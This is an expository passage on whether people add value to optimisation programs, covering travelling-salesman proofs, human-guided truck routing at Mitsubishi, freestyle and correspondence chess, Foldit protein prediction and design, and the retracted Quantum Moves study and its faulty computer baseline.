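People kept a role for longer in proving that no shorter tour exists. The usual method starts with a relaxed version of the problem, in which the computer may use fractions of a link as long as the links at every city add up to two. The computer can find the shortest answer to this version quickly, and no real tour can be shorter. The answer often contains something a tour could not, such as a closed loop through only five of the cities. Any tour has to enter and leave that group, so someone can add the condition that at least two links cross its boundary, and the computer solves the problem again. Each condition rules out an impossible answer without ruling out any tour, so if the computer's answer is ever a tour, it must be the shortest.

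Martin Grötschel solved a 120-city problem this way in his 1977 thesis. According to the Waterloo bibliography, he found the conditions and added them by hand. Researchers had used the same approach to solve a 42-city problem in 1954. Grötschel and the computer each did an essential part of the work, but other researchers were already automating his part. S. Hong's 1972 thesis described a program that found many of the conditions itself, and he tested it on problems of up to 20 cities. In 1979 A. Land tested another such program on ten 100-city problems.

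Far larger problems followed, including one with 13,509 cities in the United States, which the University of Waterloo's *Gerhard Reinelt's library TSPLIB* lists as solved on 8 May 1998. Heidelberg University's *TSPLIB* calls the program Concorde the best code for this kind of problem. In 2017 Concorde proved that a tour of 8,197 points was the shortest possible, taking under 23 hours on a single processor core, according to the University of Waterloo's *IDA8197*. Another program had found that tour in 2003 in less than four and a half hours.

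Some large problems remain unsolved, but the best tours found are close to the shortest possible. For 71,009 cities in China, the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a tour within about 0.02 per cent of a proved lower limit. That leaves a person much less room to improve on the program than Krolak, Felts and Marble had with 100 cities.

### Steering a search at Mitsubishi

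Dispatchers seldom face a problem as simple as the traveling salesman's. At the end of the 1990s, researchers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked on routing several trucks with limited loads to customers who accept deliveries only at certain hours. The aim is to use few trucks and drive a short distance. *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson et al., 2000) describes a system that let a user steer the computer's search for routes.

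The user begins with a schedule that the computer has already spent many hours on. She can move a customer to another route by hand, go back to an earlier schedule, or start a search for improvements and stop it whenever she likes. To focus the search, she marks each customer as high, medium or low mobility. The computer considers moving only the high-mobility customers, and only to routes with no low-mobility customers. If she is confident that half of the routes are right, she can mark every customer on them as low mobility and halve the size of the problem.

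Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) report in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* that, in experiments with the system, guided search did better than an equivalent amount of unguided search. They complained that designers had generally decided the user's role by intuition and set out to test which parts of the job people do well. The three participants were all software professionals or computer-science graduate students with at least eight hours' experience of the system. They worked on schedules with 100 customers, projected onto a whiteboard laid flat as a table.

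In the focusing task, each user marked the customers on ten schedules and the computer then searched for two minutes. Focused searches improved 63.3 per cent of the schedules and unfocused searches improved 50 per cent. The 50 per cent figure reflects the design, because the experimenters had chosen equal numbers of schedules that an unfocused search could and could not improve. Measured by the size of the improvements, all three users' searches were well ahead of the unfocused search during the first 30 to 40 seconds, but after two minutes only one user's searches were still ahead on average. A narrow search reaches good moves sooner but leaves out moves that a broad search will eventually try. Scott and colleagues suggested that a system could relax the user's focus as time passed.

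The users often disagreed about where to look. On one schedule all three gave the same mobility to 86 per cent of the customers, and on another they agreed on none. One user compared how full the trucks were, while others looked for overlapping routes whose customers had flexible hours. Each approach sometimes worked, so Scott and colleagues thought groups might do better than individuals.

Finding customers worth moving was harder. The ten schedules had 1,000 customers, of whom 109 could take part in an improving move of two or three customers, so random picks would be right 10.9 per cent of the time. The three users were right on 15.8, 19.1 and 9.2 per cent of their picks. The first user did only slightly better than guessing, with 9 right out of 57, against about 6 by chance. The second user's result is more convincing, with 18 right out of 94, against about 10 by chance. The users missed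 most of the customers worth moving, and they found the task frustrating. One called it brutal, and another objected that choosing the best customer to move is "what the computer is good at".

They did best at deciding when to stop. Each user watched the search report its progress on nine schedules and stopped it when further waiting seemed pointless. All three stopped after just under a minute on average, by which time they had 81, 74 and 80 per cent of the improvement that the full two minutes would have given. Always stopping at 60 seconds would have given 68 per cent, and the users did about as well as a rule of always stopping at 90 seconds. A fixed rule ignores the progress reports, but a program could use them too and stop after, say, 20 seconds without an improvement. Without a test of such a rule, the result shows only that using the progress reports helps, not that a person has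 to read them.

Scott and colleagues then gave two novices two hours of training and about 40 focusing trials each, with clearer feedback. Their searches improved 68.4 per cent of the schedules, against 55.7 per cent for the unfocused search. On a scale where 1 is the best result any search found for a schedule, the novices averaged 0.52 and the unfocused search 0.40. One novice got worse towards the end of each day and said he was tired, an effect that does not appear in a comparison of search times.

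These figures give some evidence that people can improve one particular program. Scott and colleagues warned that they do not show that guided search beats automatic search, which would require trying all the ways a computer could set the mobilities itself. They accepted that computers might one day automate whatever strategy the users had followed. Lin and Kernighan had done something like this for the travelling salesman problem thirty years earlier, when they let their program decide which links to leave alone. Michie's group had people plan routes without a computer in 1968, but Scott and colleagues did not, so their study lacks a baseline for people working alone as well as the best baseline for the machine.

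### Constraints that nobody wrote down

The better argument for a person at the screen is that the program may be solving the wrong problem. Scott and colleagues pointed out that an automatic method finds the best answer only to the description it receives, which always simplifies the real problem. In their example, someone drawing up a monthly work schedule probably cannot put all her experience of judging schedules into the computer, so its schedule may conflict with what the staff have learned from doing the work. She also has to explain the schedule to them and change it when new needs arise. Scott and colleagues expected people to understand a solution better if they had helped to make it, but did not test this.

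A faster program does not remove this difficulty, which also arose with the hospital rota in the opening section. Suppose the program finds a delivery round of 100 kilometres, and the dispatcher chooses one of 103 because the shorter round would bring a lorry past a school just as the children leave. Her plan is 3 per cent worse on the written objective, so a benchmark would count her choice as a mistake, but her employer would probably think she had improved the plan.

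Somebody who sees only the lengths cannot tell her choice from a plain error, and a dispatcher who overrules the program out of habit can give the same kind of reason. To distinguish a good choice from an error or a habit, a researcher would have to look at what happened on the road, for example how many deliveries were late and how often drivers had to abandon the plan. The computer can still measure both rounds, but that no longer settles which is better, because the shorter one is not always better.

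This advantage can shrink too, because a dispatcher who notices a constraint can often state it, and the program can then apply it. The salesman's problem has only distances. The truck-dispatching problem has several trucks with limited loads, and the Mitsubishi problem adds delivery hours, which somebody using a simpler program would have had to keep in mind. A graph-drawing system by do Nascimento and Eades, which Scott and colleagues mention, let users add constraints while the program was running, as soon as they saw that a constraint mattered. The dispatcher still has the advantage of knowing things that nobody has yet written down, and there may always be some of these in a business where customers and roads keep changing.

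The Mitsubishi experiments could not measure this, because the users and the program worked from the same complete description of the problem. A test would need real deliveries and a dispatcher who knows the customers. To give the program a fair chance on its own, she would first enter every constraint she could think of, and then see whether she still found reasons to change its routes.

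## Chess played by people with engines

A dispatcher may know something about the roads that is missing from her program, but a chess player has no such advantage, because the program has the complete rules and the full position. Chess results are also clear, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. In chess, an engine is a program that evaluates positions and picks moves, and a centaur is a person who plays with an engine's help.

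### From León to freestyle

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. A year later he played the Bulgarian Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each man could run any chess software on a PC during the game. Kasparov called this advanced chess.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov (2010) recalled playing Topalov at advanced chess, in which both players could consult computers. He wrote that the programs prevented tactical blunders and left the players free to think about strategy, though the clock gave them little time to consult. They drew 3–3, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov concluded that the computer had cancelled his advantage in calculation, but ten games are too few to be sure of that. Because both players had computers, the match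 also could not show whether either played better than his program would have alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a survey of chess research, treats as an empirical question whether advanced chess became real joint play or remained a person deciding alone with a computer's help.

In 2005 the German company ChessBase ran a more open competition on its Playchess server. Entrants in this "freestyle" tournament could consult programs, books, grandmasters (players with the highest title in chess) or anyone else, and could play anonymously under a nickname. The sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, was developing a chess supercomputer called Hydra and entered two versions of it.

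### The 2005 tournament

Forty-eight entrants from twenty countries played in a qualifier. The best of them joined titled players and leading computer teams in a main event of eight rounds, with 60 minutes a side for each game plus 15 seconds a move. Eight teams then went on to knockout matches of four games. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives the main-event scores, and these are the entrants that matter most here:

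| Entrant | Who was playing | Main event | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | two amateurs with three computers | 6.5 of 8 | won the tournament |
| V_Dobrov | a grandmaster, a strong colleague and computers | 5.5 of 8 | lost the final |
| Tank1 | grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev with a computer | 5.5 of 8 | came third |
| Dieb Fritz | an engine alone on a four-processor server | 5 of 8 | lost in the quarter-finals |
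| Ares01 | Hydra on 32 processors, with human intervention | 4 of 8 | missed the quarter-finals |
| Zor_champ | Hydra on 16 processors, alone | 3.5 of 8 | missed the quarter-finals |

ZackS had also won the qualifier, with 6 out of 7, and spectators guessed that Kasparov was behind the name. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the team was Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire, whose US ratings were 1685 and just under 1400. Chess ratings predict results. A player whose rating is d points below the opponent's should score on average

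1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points a game, counting a draw as half. Kosyrev had an international rating of 2542, so Cramton could expect about seven points from a thousand games against him without a computer. The US and international scales differ somewhat, but the engines had plainly made an enormous difference to the two amateurs. That is augmentation, and it leaves open how they compared with the engines.

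Cramton and Stephen used ordinary PCs, the slowest a 1.6 GHz Pentium. They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man investigated different lines, and when one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They also knew how each engine tended to judge particular kinds of position. Engines of that time searched to a limited depth and could misjudge a position whose consequences lay beyond it, a problem players call the horizon effect. Cramton and Stephen considered getting past this limit one of their strengths. They admitted to struggling in very complex positions, where they ran out of time.

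Stephen was a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics, and had played more than 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server. His preparation showed in the final, which the pair won with one victory and three draws. For the deciding game they chose an opening he had tested in hundreds of engine games. White's sixteenth move, in a position listed in opening books as satisfactory for Black, came from a correspondence game Stephen had found months earlier. By then the pair had gained time on the clock, while Dobrov had been spending two or three minutes on each move.

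At move 23 they moved the queen instead of making the pawn move that nearly all their engines ranked first. They expected that Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen to advance his central pawns. Four moves later Fritz still rated Black slightly better, but by move 34 almost any engine would rate White as winning. The queen move was good enough to win, but the engines' pawn move might have won as well, so the game doesn't establish that the players corrected a mistake by the engines.

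### Kasparov's claim about process

In his 2010 essay, Kasparov argued that the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers offset the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other entrants' faster machines. He wrote that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

The evidence against computers playing alone was weak. People intervened in the larger Hydra's games, and its team had installed a version two days before the event without fully testing it, so its failure is weak evidence about unaided engines. The smaller Hydra did play alone, but only for eight games. If evenly matched sides draw 40 per cent of their games, an average entrant will score between 3 and 5 out of 8 about three times in four, so chance could easily explain the difference between the smaller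 Hydra and Dieb Fritz.

Kosyrev's victory over Dieb Fritz is better evidence, because he won with the weaker machine. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes a game in which the engine trapped its own bishop behind its pawns and lost the ending. ChessBase wondered whether Kosyrev had planned this from move 17, since engines could not plan that far ahead. But he offered a draw at move 18, which suggests he did not yet see a winning ending. ChessBase also noted that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The standings do not show how many of the 43 starters were engines playing alone, so we cannot tell whether those engines did worse than their numbers would predict.

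Nobody entered the three New Hampshire computers without their owners. A fair test of what the owners added would have used the same engines, opening preparation and time, with a program making the final choice of move. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled all measured how well the machine did alone, but a freestyle tournament only recorded who beat whom.

Kasparov's comparison with the grandmasters has somewhat better support. On the same assumption about draws, about one average entrant in 55 would score at least 6.5 out of 8 by luck, so a field of 43 might well contain one. Luck is much less likely to explain that score together with 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and wins in three knockout matches. ZackS was probably among the strongest entrants, but "process" could mean several things, since the two men shared the analysis, prepared their openings thoroughly and had long experience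 with engines. They had low ratings at ordinary chess, but it is misleading to call them weak at the game they were playing.

### What happened as engines improved

The organisers held eight freestyle events between 2005 and 2008, and Kasparov's essay discussed only the first. The later results were less clear. A Hydra team won the second event under the nickname Zor_champ, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Hydra had used the same nickname when it played unattended in the first event, but ChessBase called the winner of the second a team, so we cannot safely credit the machine alone.

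In 2007 a 32-processor computer playing without human help came first among 112 entrants in the stage before the final of the sixth event (Nickel 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It then finished only sixth of the ten finalists. Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, both International Masters, the title below grandmaster, won the final (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Vasik Rajlich had also written Rybka, one of the strongest engines, so their success is weak evidence that modest players with a good method will prevail. However, ChessBase reported that Cramton qualified for the final of the eighth event under another name, which makes the 2005 victory look less like a fluke.

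A few hundred results are too few to measure small differences in strength, so some researchers also judge the moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a revision of a 2010 study, examines games from these eight events and from computer championships. The older version analysed them with Rybka 3. In this kind of analysis, an engine evaluates each position and records how much worse the player's move was than the engine's own choice, so each game supplies dozens of measurements. This method may overrate players who took advice from the same engine or an earlier version of it, and several finalists in the eighth event had ties to Rybka.

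Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, gathered the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017. They identified 112 players and compared their results in three formats:

| Format | Games | Drawn |
|---|---|---|
| People without engines | 4,929 | 39% |
| Centaurs against centaurs | 905 | 54% |
| Engines against engines | 122 | 77% |

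In ordinary chess, a rating about 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by some 22 percentage points. In centaur games the player's rating made almost no difference, and Krakowski and colleagues found no sign that the engine's rating mattered either. The player's earlier record in centaur games did predict results. A player whose record was one standard deviation better was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. Of the 12 tournament winners whose backgrounds they could trace, ten had studied computing or data science. Only six had an official chess rating, and their ratings averaged 1,994, well below grandmaster level.

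These results support Kasparov's view that skill with engines differs from skill at chess. They do not show that centaurs are better than engines, since centaurs in these tournaments played other centaurs. A player could also have a good record because of faster hardware or a larger opening database, even if they left the computer to run unattended. The engine tournaments also included human work, because people chose the engines, tuned them and prepared their openings. The rise in draws from 54 to 77 per cent does not prove that removing people made play more accurate, because the engine tournaments began in 2014, nine years after the first centaur events, and engines had improved greatly by then.

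Engines and centaurs met again in the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants each played 29 games. Anson Williams, a veteran of the format, won with 20.5 points, according to The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Alvin Alcala came second. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes a game in which he prepared an opening that he expected his opponent Akhtar, an engine playing automatically, to handle badly. This depended more on knowing the opponent's habits than on finding better moves than his own engine. Evidence became scarcer after that. Ozymandias (2019), a player writing on a centaur chess forum, counted only three sponsored events worth mentioning in the previous decade.

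### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess has lasted longer. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines and tablebases, which are databases of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Opponents send each other their moves and may spend days on a single one, so they have time to examine an engine's analysis carefully.

Decisive games have become rare in top-level correspondence chess. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in October 2022. According to a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. Even that player's losses may not have come from bad moves, because a contributor checked a couple of them with the engine Stockfish and found the final positions level. By November 2025, readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same*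 were debating rules that would let one side claim a "favoured draw". One complained that such rules belonged in correspondence chess, where he thought the engines played flawlessly.

Draws also become more common when people play better without engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75 per cent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. It attributes the change to players making far fewer mistakes. Many experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, two sides that avoid serious errors will draw even if one understands the position better.

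A long run of draws could therefore mean that people add nothing, or that they find slightly better moves that never win because the opponent's engine can still hold the draw. Either way, a person's contribution hardly affects the results any more. We cannot tell from the championships which explanation is correct, because every player has an engine and nobody enters the same engine without a person.

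### What a person might still add

The strongest case that a person adds something to the engine concerns openings. Stephen chose a line he had tested at length, and Alcala chose one to suit a particular engine. An automatic player can also use a prepared opening once somebody has loaded it, so the person then contributes mainly before the game and adds less by watching it. Choosing an opening for a particular opponent is harder to automate this way, but it depends on the opponent being predictable.

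Choosing between engines helped players more when the engines had different weaknesses. Krakowski and colleagues recount how engines that evaluated positions with neural networks, programs that learn from examples or from their own games, challenged Stockfish, an older kind of engine. Stockfish added a neural network of its own in 2020 and regained the engine championship. Players then had less reason to consult both kinds of engine, since one program combined much of what they offered. Engines may still recommend different moves in some positions, but the player has to know which recommendation to follow.

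Cramton and Stephen used their extra time on the clock to test plans in the position that decided the final. Engines also manage their time, and the freestyle results do not separate the effect of good timing from that of good preparation.

Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated the choice between moves without live players. He paired Maia, a program that imitates human moves, with Leela, a stronger engine that learned by playing itself, and found that the two had considerable potential to do better together. This suggests that a weaker player can be right often enough to help a stronger one, at least at the strength he simulated. He also trained a network that started with no chess expertise to recognise which of the two had the better move in a position, and it did so better than the expert he compared it with. So even where human moves are useful, a program may be better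 at deciding when to play them.

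## Puzzle games for science: Foldit and Quantum Moves

Freestyle chess didn't show how well the winners' computers would have played alone, because nobody entered them without their owners. The makers of two online games, Foldit and Quantum Moves, did compare people with software working alone. Members of the public worked on a research problem in each game, and the scientists reported that some players had found answers the software missed. Foldit's main results, on the shapes of proteins, have stood. The makers of Quantum Moves, a game about moving single atoms, withdrew their claim four years after publishing it because they had compared the players with a faulty program.

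### How Foldit divides the work

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but measuring the shape takes laborious experiments, so they want to predict it. They usually assume the chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, estimates the energy of any proposed shape. Overlapping atoms raise the energy. Hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between parts of the chain, lower it, as does burying the water-repelling amino acids in the middle of the protein.

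Even a small protein has about 1,000 degrees of freedom, or separate ways it can move, so no computer can try every shape. Rosetta mixes random moves with systematic ones. It replaces parts of the chain with fragments from known proteins and turns some joints at random. It then rearranges the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone, and moves the model to the nearest low-energy shape. It keeps or discards the new shape depending on its energy, then tries again.

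Some of this ran on volunteers' home computers, with a screen saver that showed the protein folding. Foldit grew out of letters from volunteers who thought the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better, as Baker recalled in the interview *Protein designer David Baker* (2020).

In *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2010) describe replacing Rosetta's random moves with players' decisions and keeping the systematic ones as buttons. "Shake" rearranges the side chains, and "wiggle" adjusts the model to lower its energy. Players can pull on the chain, rotate part of it, or attach "rubber bands" that draw two parts together. They can also freeze a part they think is right, much as the users at Mitsubishi marked customers as low mobility. The score is the Rosetta energy with the sign reversed, so lower energy earns more points.

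### Ten blind puzzles

Cooper and colleagues tested the players on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. Players and Rosetta's best automatic procedure, rebuild and refine, began from the same models. When the experimental structures came out, the team compared them with the best-scoring model from each side. The error below is roughly the typical distance, in ångströms (Å), between matching points on the predicted and real backbones. The bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

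| Protein (database code) | Amino acids | Players' error | Rosetta's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2kpo | 99 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 2kky | 102 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 2kpt | 116 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 3lur | 158 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 3epu | 136 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 2kpm | 81 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 2kk1 | 135 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 3nuf | 105 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 2ki0 | 36 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 2knr | 118 | 10.6 | 5.7 |

The players did better than Rosetta on the first five of the ten proteins, though by a wide margin only on the first two, and about as well on the next three. Rosetta came closer on the last two, but its models were still basically wrong. Both sides had to choose their entry by energy alone, so neither benefited from hindsight. However, the comparison is between the best result from a whole crowd and a single procedure, and ten proteins is a small sample.

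The players did badly on 2ki0, the smallest protein, where they had to start from a straight chain. Cooper and colleagues concluded that people are better at correcting faults in a partly correct model than at folding a chain from nothing. Nobody measured how well people fold proteins without a computer, but they would surely do very badly.

### Why it helped to make the score worse

In the 2kpo puzzle, the starting model had two neighbouring strands in the wrong order. To swap them, a player had to unravel a good part of the protein, which made the energy much worse, and then put it back together. The top-scoring player did this within a two-hour stretch of play. Only 8 per cent of players made the swap. Rosetta's runs reached some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energies were high, and its final model was slightly further from the true structure than the starting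 model.

A search that accepted only improvements would stop at the first shape that no small change could improve, a local minimum. Programs like Rosetta therefore accept some steps that make the energy worse. Under a common rule, the Metropolis criterion, the chance of accepting a step that raises the energy by ΔE is

e^(−ΔE/T)

where T is a setting that controls how tolerant the search is. Suppose a swap takes ten steps, each of which raises the energy by 3T. The program accepts each one about 5 per cent of the time, and all ten in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. It can try again after a rejection, but it is much more likely to slip back down than to keep climbing. Raising T makes the climb easier, but the program then also accepts a great many useless changes.

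A player who sees that the strands are in the wrong order can make all ten moves on purpose. She knows roughly what structure she wants, so a poor score along the way does not stop her. One player told National Geographic that experience meant looking at a structure and noticing the areas that "don't look right".

### A protein from a monkey virus

Foldit's best-known success came the next year and involved a protease, an enzyme that the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus needs to mature. The virus causes a form of AIDS in monkeys. Researchers had crystals of the protease but had failed for more than a decade to work out its structure from them. Measuring the X-rays that a crystal scatters gives the strength of each wave but not its phase, the position of its peaks and troughs, and researchers need both to picture the protein. They can estimate the phases from a model of a similar protein, a method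 called molecular replacement, but this fails if the model is too inaccurate.

In all earlier crystal structures of such proteases, two copies were joined, but in these crystals the copies were separate. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011), in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*, later found that the single copies in the earlier structures differed from the real one by about 2 Å in the core and by 3.5 Å or more overall, mostly because a loop called the flap lay in a different place. Nuclear magnetic resonance had given rough models of a separate copy, but these had not worked either. The automatic method MR-Rosetta had also failed, though it succeeded more than half the time with starting models of similar quality.

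In *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players* (2011), Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues gave Foldit players the problem, the ten rough models from nuclear magnetic resonance, and three weeks to work on it. Three members of one team, the Contenders, made the main advances. A player called spvincent combined pieces of several models and corrected the strands, grabhorn improved the core, and mimi tucked in a loop. Players produced over a million models. The researchers tested the top-scoring ones against the X-ray data, and mimi's stood out. Within hours, standard software showed that it was almost certainly right, and the team finished the structure a few days later.

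The X-ray data provide a check independent of Rosetta's energy, and ten years of failed attempts are a much better test of the machine's limits than one run of one program. But the researchers picked this protein from a list of MR-Rosetta's failures, so the comparison could only favor the players. It shows that the opportunity, as defined in the opening section, was above zero, but not how large it was.

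The same paper's results from CASP in 2010 give a better idea of how often players helped. CASP is a biennial contest in predicting protein structures that experimenters are about to publish. On proteins with known relatives, the players did worse than the best methods. On proteins without known relatives, they started from Rosetta's own models, which were already at local minima of the energy. Nearly every change made the score worse, and the players mostly settled for tiny adjustments. They were evidently less willing to accept a temporarily worse score when they could not see what was wrong. The exception was a protein for which Rosetta had ranked a very accurate model fourth out of five. A team called the Void Crushers chose that model and improved it, producing the best prediction of any group.

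The automatic method kept improving. *Advances in Rosetta structure prediction for difficult molecular-replacement problems* (2013) reports a version of MR-Rosetta that let more of the chain move during rebuilding. It produced clearly better models for two of nine test proteins and slightly better ones for two more. But all nine tests started from a model correctly placed in the crystal. Nobody had such a placement for the protease, so the tests don't show whether the new version could have solved it. The researchers acknowledged that the method could still get stuck in local minima.

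### Strategies that players wrote down

From June 2009, Foldit players could save a sequence of moves as a "recipe", a small program that others could run, copy and change. *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (Khatib, Cooper and colleagues, 2011) reports that over three and a half months in 2010, 721 players ran 5,488 recipes a total of 158,682 times.

The most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, was written by a player called vertex, who adapted it from someone else's. It weakens the repulsion between atoms so that the protein can squeeze into a tighter shape, restores the repulsion, lets the protein relax, and repeats the cycle. Many of the squeezed shapes would have very bad normal scores, so the recipe automated a general form of the players' uphill moves. Baker's laboratory had also developed almost the same method, called Fast Relax, but had not yet published it.

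The researchers compared the methods on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse reached low energies faster than Classic Relax, which Rosetta had used since 2002, but Fast Relax did better than both. Fast Relax had more powerful tools, so they also rewrote it to use only the game's tools. This version did worse than Blue Fuse in runs under 200 seconds and better in longer ones. Players typically ran Blue Fuse for about two minutes.

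So players without access to most of Rosetta's code found a better method than the one its developers had published. Once they had written it as a recipe, the computer could run it alone, but players still decided which recipe to run, on which part of the protein, and when. Khatib and colleagues found no recipe that produced top models without human intervention.

### Designing new proteins

In prediction, the player is given the amino acids and looks for the shape, whereas in design the player invents a shape and then looks for a sequence that will fold into it. In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019) gave players a straight chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids and a week to turn it into a protein.

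The first top-scoring designs were useless. They were long spirals with no core, which had very low energy but would not have held any one stable shape. A design's energy does not show whether some other shape would have lower energy still. The researchers added rules, including a requirement for a buried core, and then made 12 new designs in the laboratory, six of which folded.

These designs were all bundles of spirals, because players had learned that other kinds scored worse. The researchers limited how much of a protein could be spiral, so the players turned to mixed designs that looked as good as an expert's. Only 4 of the 37 that the researchers tested folded properly. The players had bent the backbone into strained positions that Rosetta did not penalise enough. Scientists had not noticed this flaw because they usually built their designs from pieces of natural proteins, which are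 seldom strained in this way. The researchers corrected Rosetta's energy function and added tools for making unstrained shapes, and 46 of the next 97 designs folded.

Of the 146 designs, 56 worked. They came from 36 players and included 20 different folds, one of them unknown in nature. The team measured detailed structures for four of them, and these were within 1.7 Å of what the players had intended. Five players made one of the four together, and they went back to an earlier version to try another path 17 times, whereas a standard Rosetta design run branches twice.

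Koepnick and colleagues report that 47 per cent is better than earlier success rates for designs of this kind. Those rates came from other projects at other times, and the researchers did not put automatic designs through the same laboratory tests, so this comparison is weaker evidence of what the machine can do alone than the 2010 one. The jump from 11 to 47 per cent is easier to interpret. The players did not know that the energy function was wrong, but their pursuit of high scores exposed the fault, and the scientists then worked out what it was. A dispatcher, by contrast, may notice for herself that the program has left something out.

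### After AlphaFold

All these comparisons are with Rosetta and other programs of its time. At CASP in late 2020, AlphaFold, a neural network from the company DeepMind, predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments could measure them, without a person steering the search. It had learned from known structures and from comparisons of related sequences in different species. DeepMind released the program in 2021, and biologists with a new sequence now generally start from its prediction.

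Players therefore outperformed automatic methods on some hard prediction problems for about a decade at most, and they had never done so on ordinary CASP targets. We can't fairly test AlphaFold on the monkey-virus protease, because the protease's structure has been public since 2011 and AlphaFold was trained on public structures.

Foldit had already begun to move from prediction to design. In a commentary on the 2019 study, Koepnick and Haydon wrote that players were starting to design proteins that bind to medical targets. Players also improve models that scientists have built from experimental data. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) notes that about 85 per cent of published protein crystal structures contain discernible errors. It describes a contest in which trained crystallographers, students, Foldit players and automatic programs separately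 modelled the same protein from X-ray data. Once the organisers left out the disordered parts of the protein, a team of players had the most accurate structure. The contest covered only one protein and took place before the recent AI methods. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) describes a series of puzzles that continues this work.

In another mode of the game, players design small molecules that might become drugs. According to *Drugit* (2025), players proposed several thousand molecules in ten rounds, and software and a panel of experts chose which ones chemists should make. One bound to its target protein in the way the player had intended. This shows that the process can work, but one success is weak evidence about whether players find such molecules more often than a program would.

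### Quantum Moves and its missing baseline

Physicists at Aarhus University in Denmark created the game Quantum Moves. In some designs for a quantum computer, each atom stores a piece of information and laser light holds the atoms in a grid. Jacob Sherson, one of the physicists, compared this to eggs in a tray. To calculate, the computer has to pick up an atom with a focused laser beam and carry it elsewhere. According to ZME Science, moving the atom too fast disturbs it, and moving it too slowly lets its quantum state decay on the way. The quantum speed limit is the shortest time in which a perfect move is possible. The game showed the atom as a liquid that sloshed as the player dragged it across the screen, and the player had to deliver it quickly without spilling.

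A computer can work on the same problem by simulating a path for the laser, measuring how well the atom arrives, and repeatedly adjusting the path to do better, starting from many different paths. Sherson told ScienceNordic that the computer had tried 100 million times without finding a solution shorter than 0.26 seconds, and that some players had found one. In 2016 *Nature* published the result as *Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games*, by Sørensen, Pedersen and colleagues. They suggested that people solve such problems by forming simple strategies that greatly reduce the number of possibilities. They also reported that starting the computer from the players' solutions gave still better results, which was a claim of complementarity relative to the computer alone.

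In 2018 the physicist Dries Sels, who had not worked on the game, showed that a simple algorithm did better than the players. In December 2019 another outside researcher, Grønlund, found the reason for the discrepancy. ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* explains that the team had programmed its optimisation algorithm incorrectly and had therefore compared the players with a "severely handicapped" one. With the mistake corrected, the computer alone did about as well as the people and computer together had done in the original paper. Aarhus University told its physics staff that it was incorrect to say players had succeeded where numerical methods failed.

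*Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at the authors' request. An editor's note on Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task* quotes their reason, "an error in our computer code" that invalidated the quantitative results. The error was in the figures for the computer, and the players' solutions were real.

### How hard anyone tried with the machine

Quantum Moves shows how easily a study can satisfy the condition for complementarity by accident. The machine's loss in that condition means the loss of the best available method, but a researcher can only measure the methods she tries, so

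L(method tried) ≥ L(machine)

A weak or faulty computer method can therefore make the pair look better than it is, but never worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pair moves an atom in 0.22 seconds, the program the researchers tried needs 0.26, and a better program would need 0.21. The pair beat the only program in the study but would have lost to the better one.

Running the same program more often does little to solve this. If each run starts from a different path, 100 million runs protect against an unlucky start, but they all share any mistake in the code. Sels used a different method, which gave a better test than millions more runs of the original would have.

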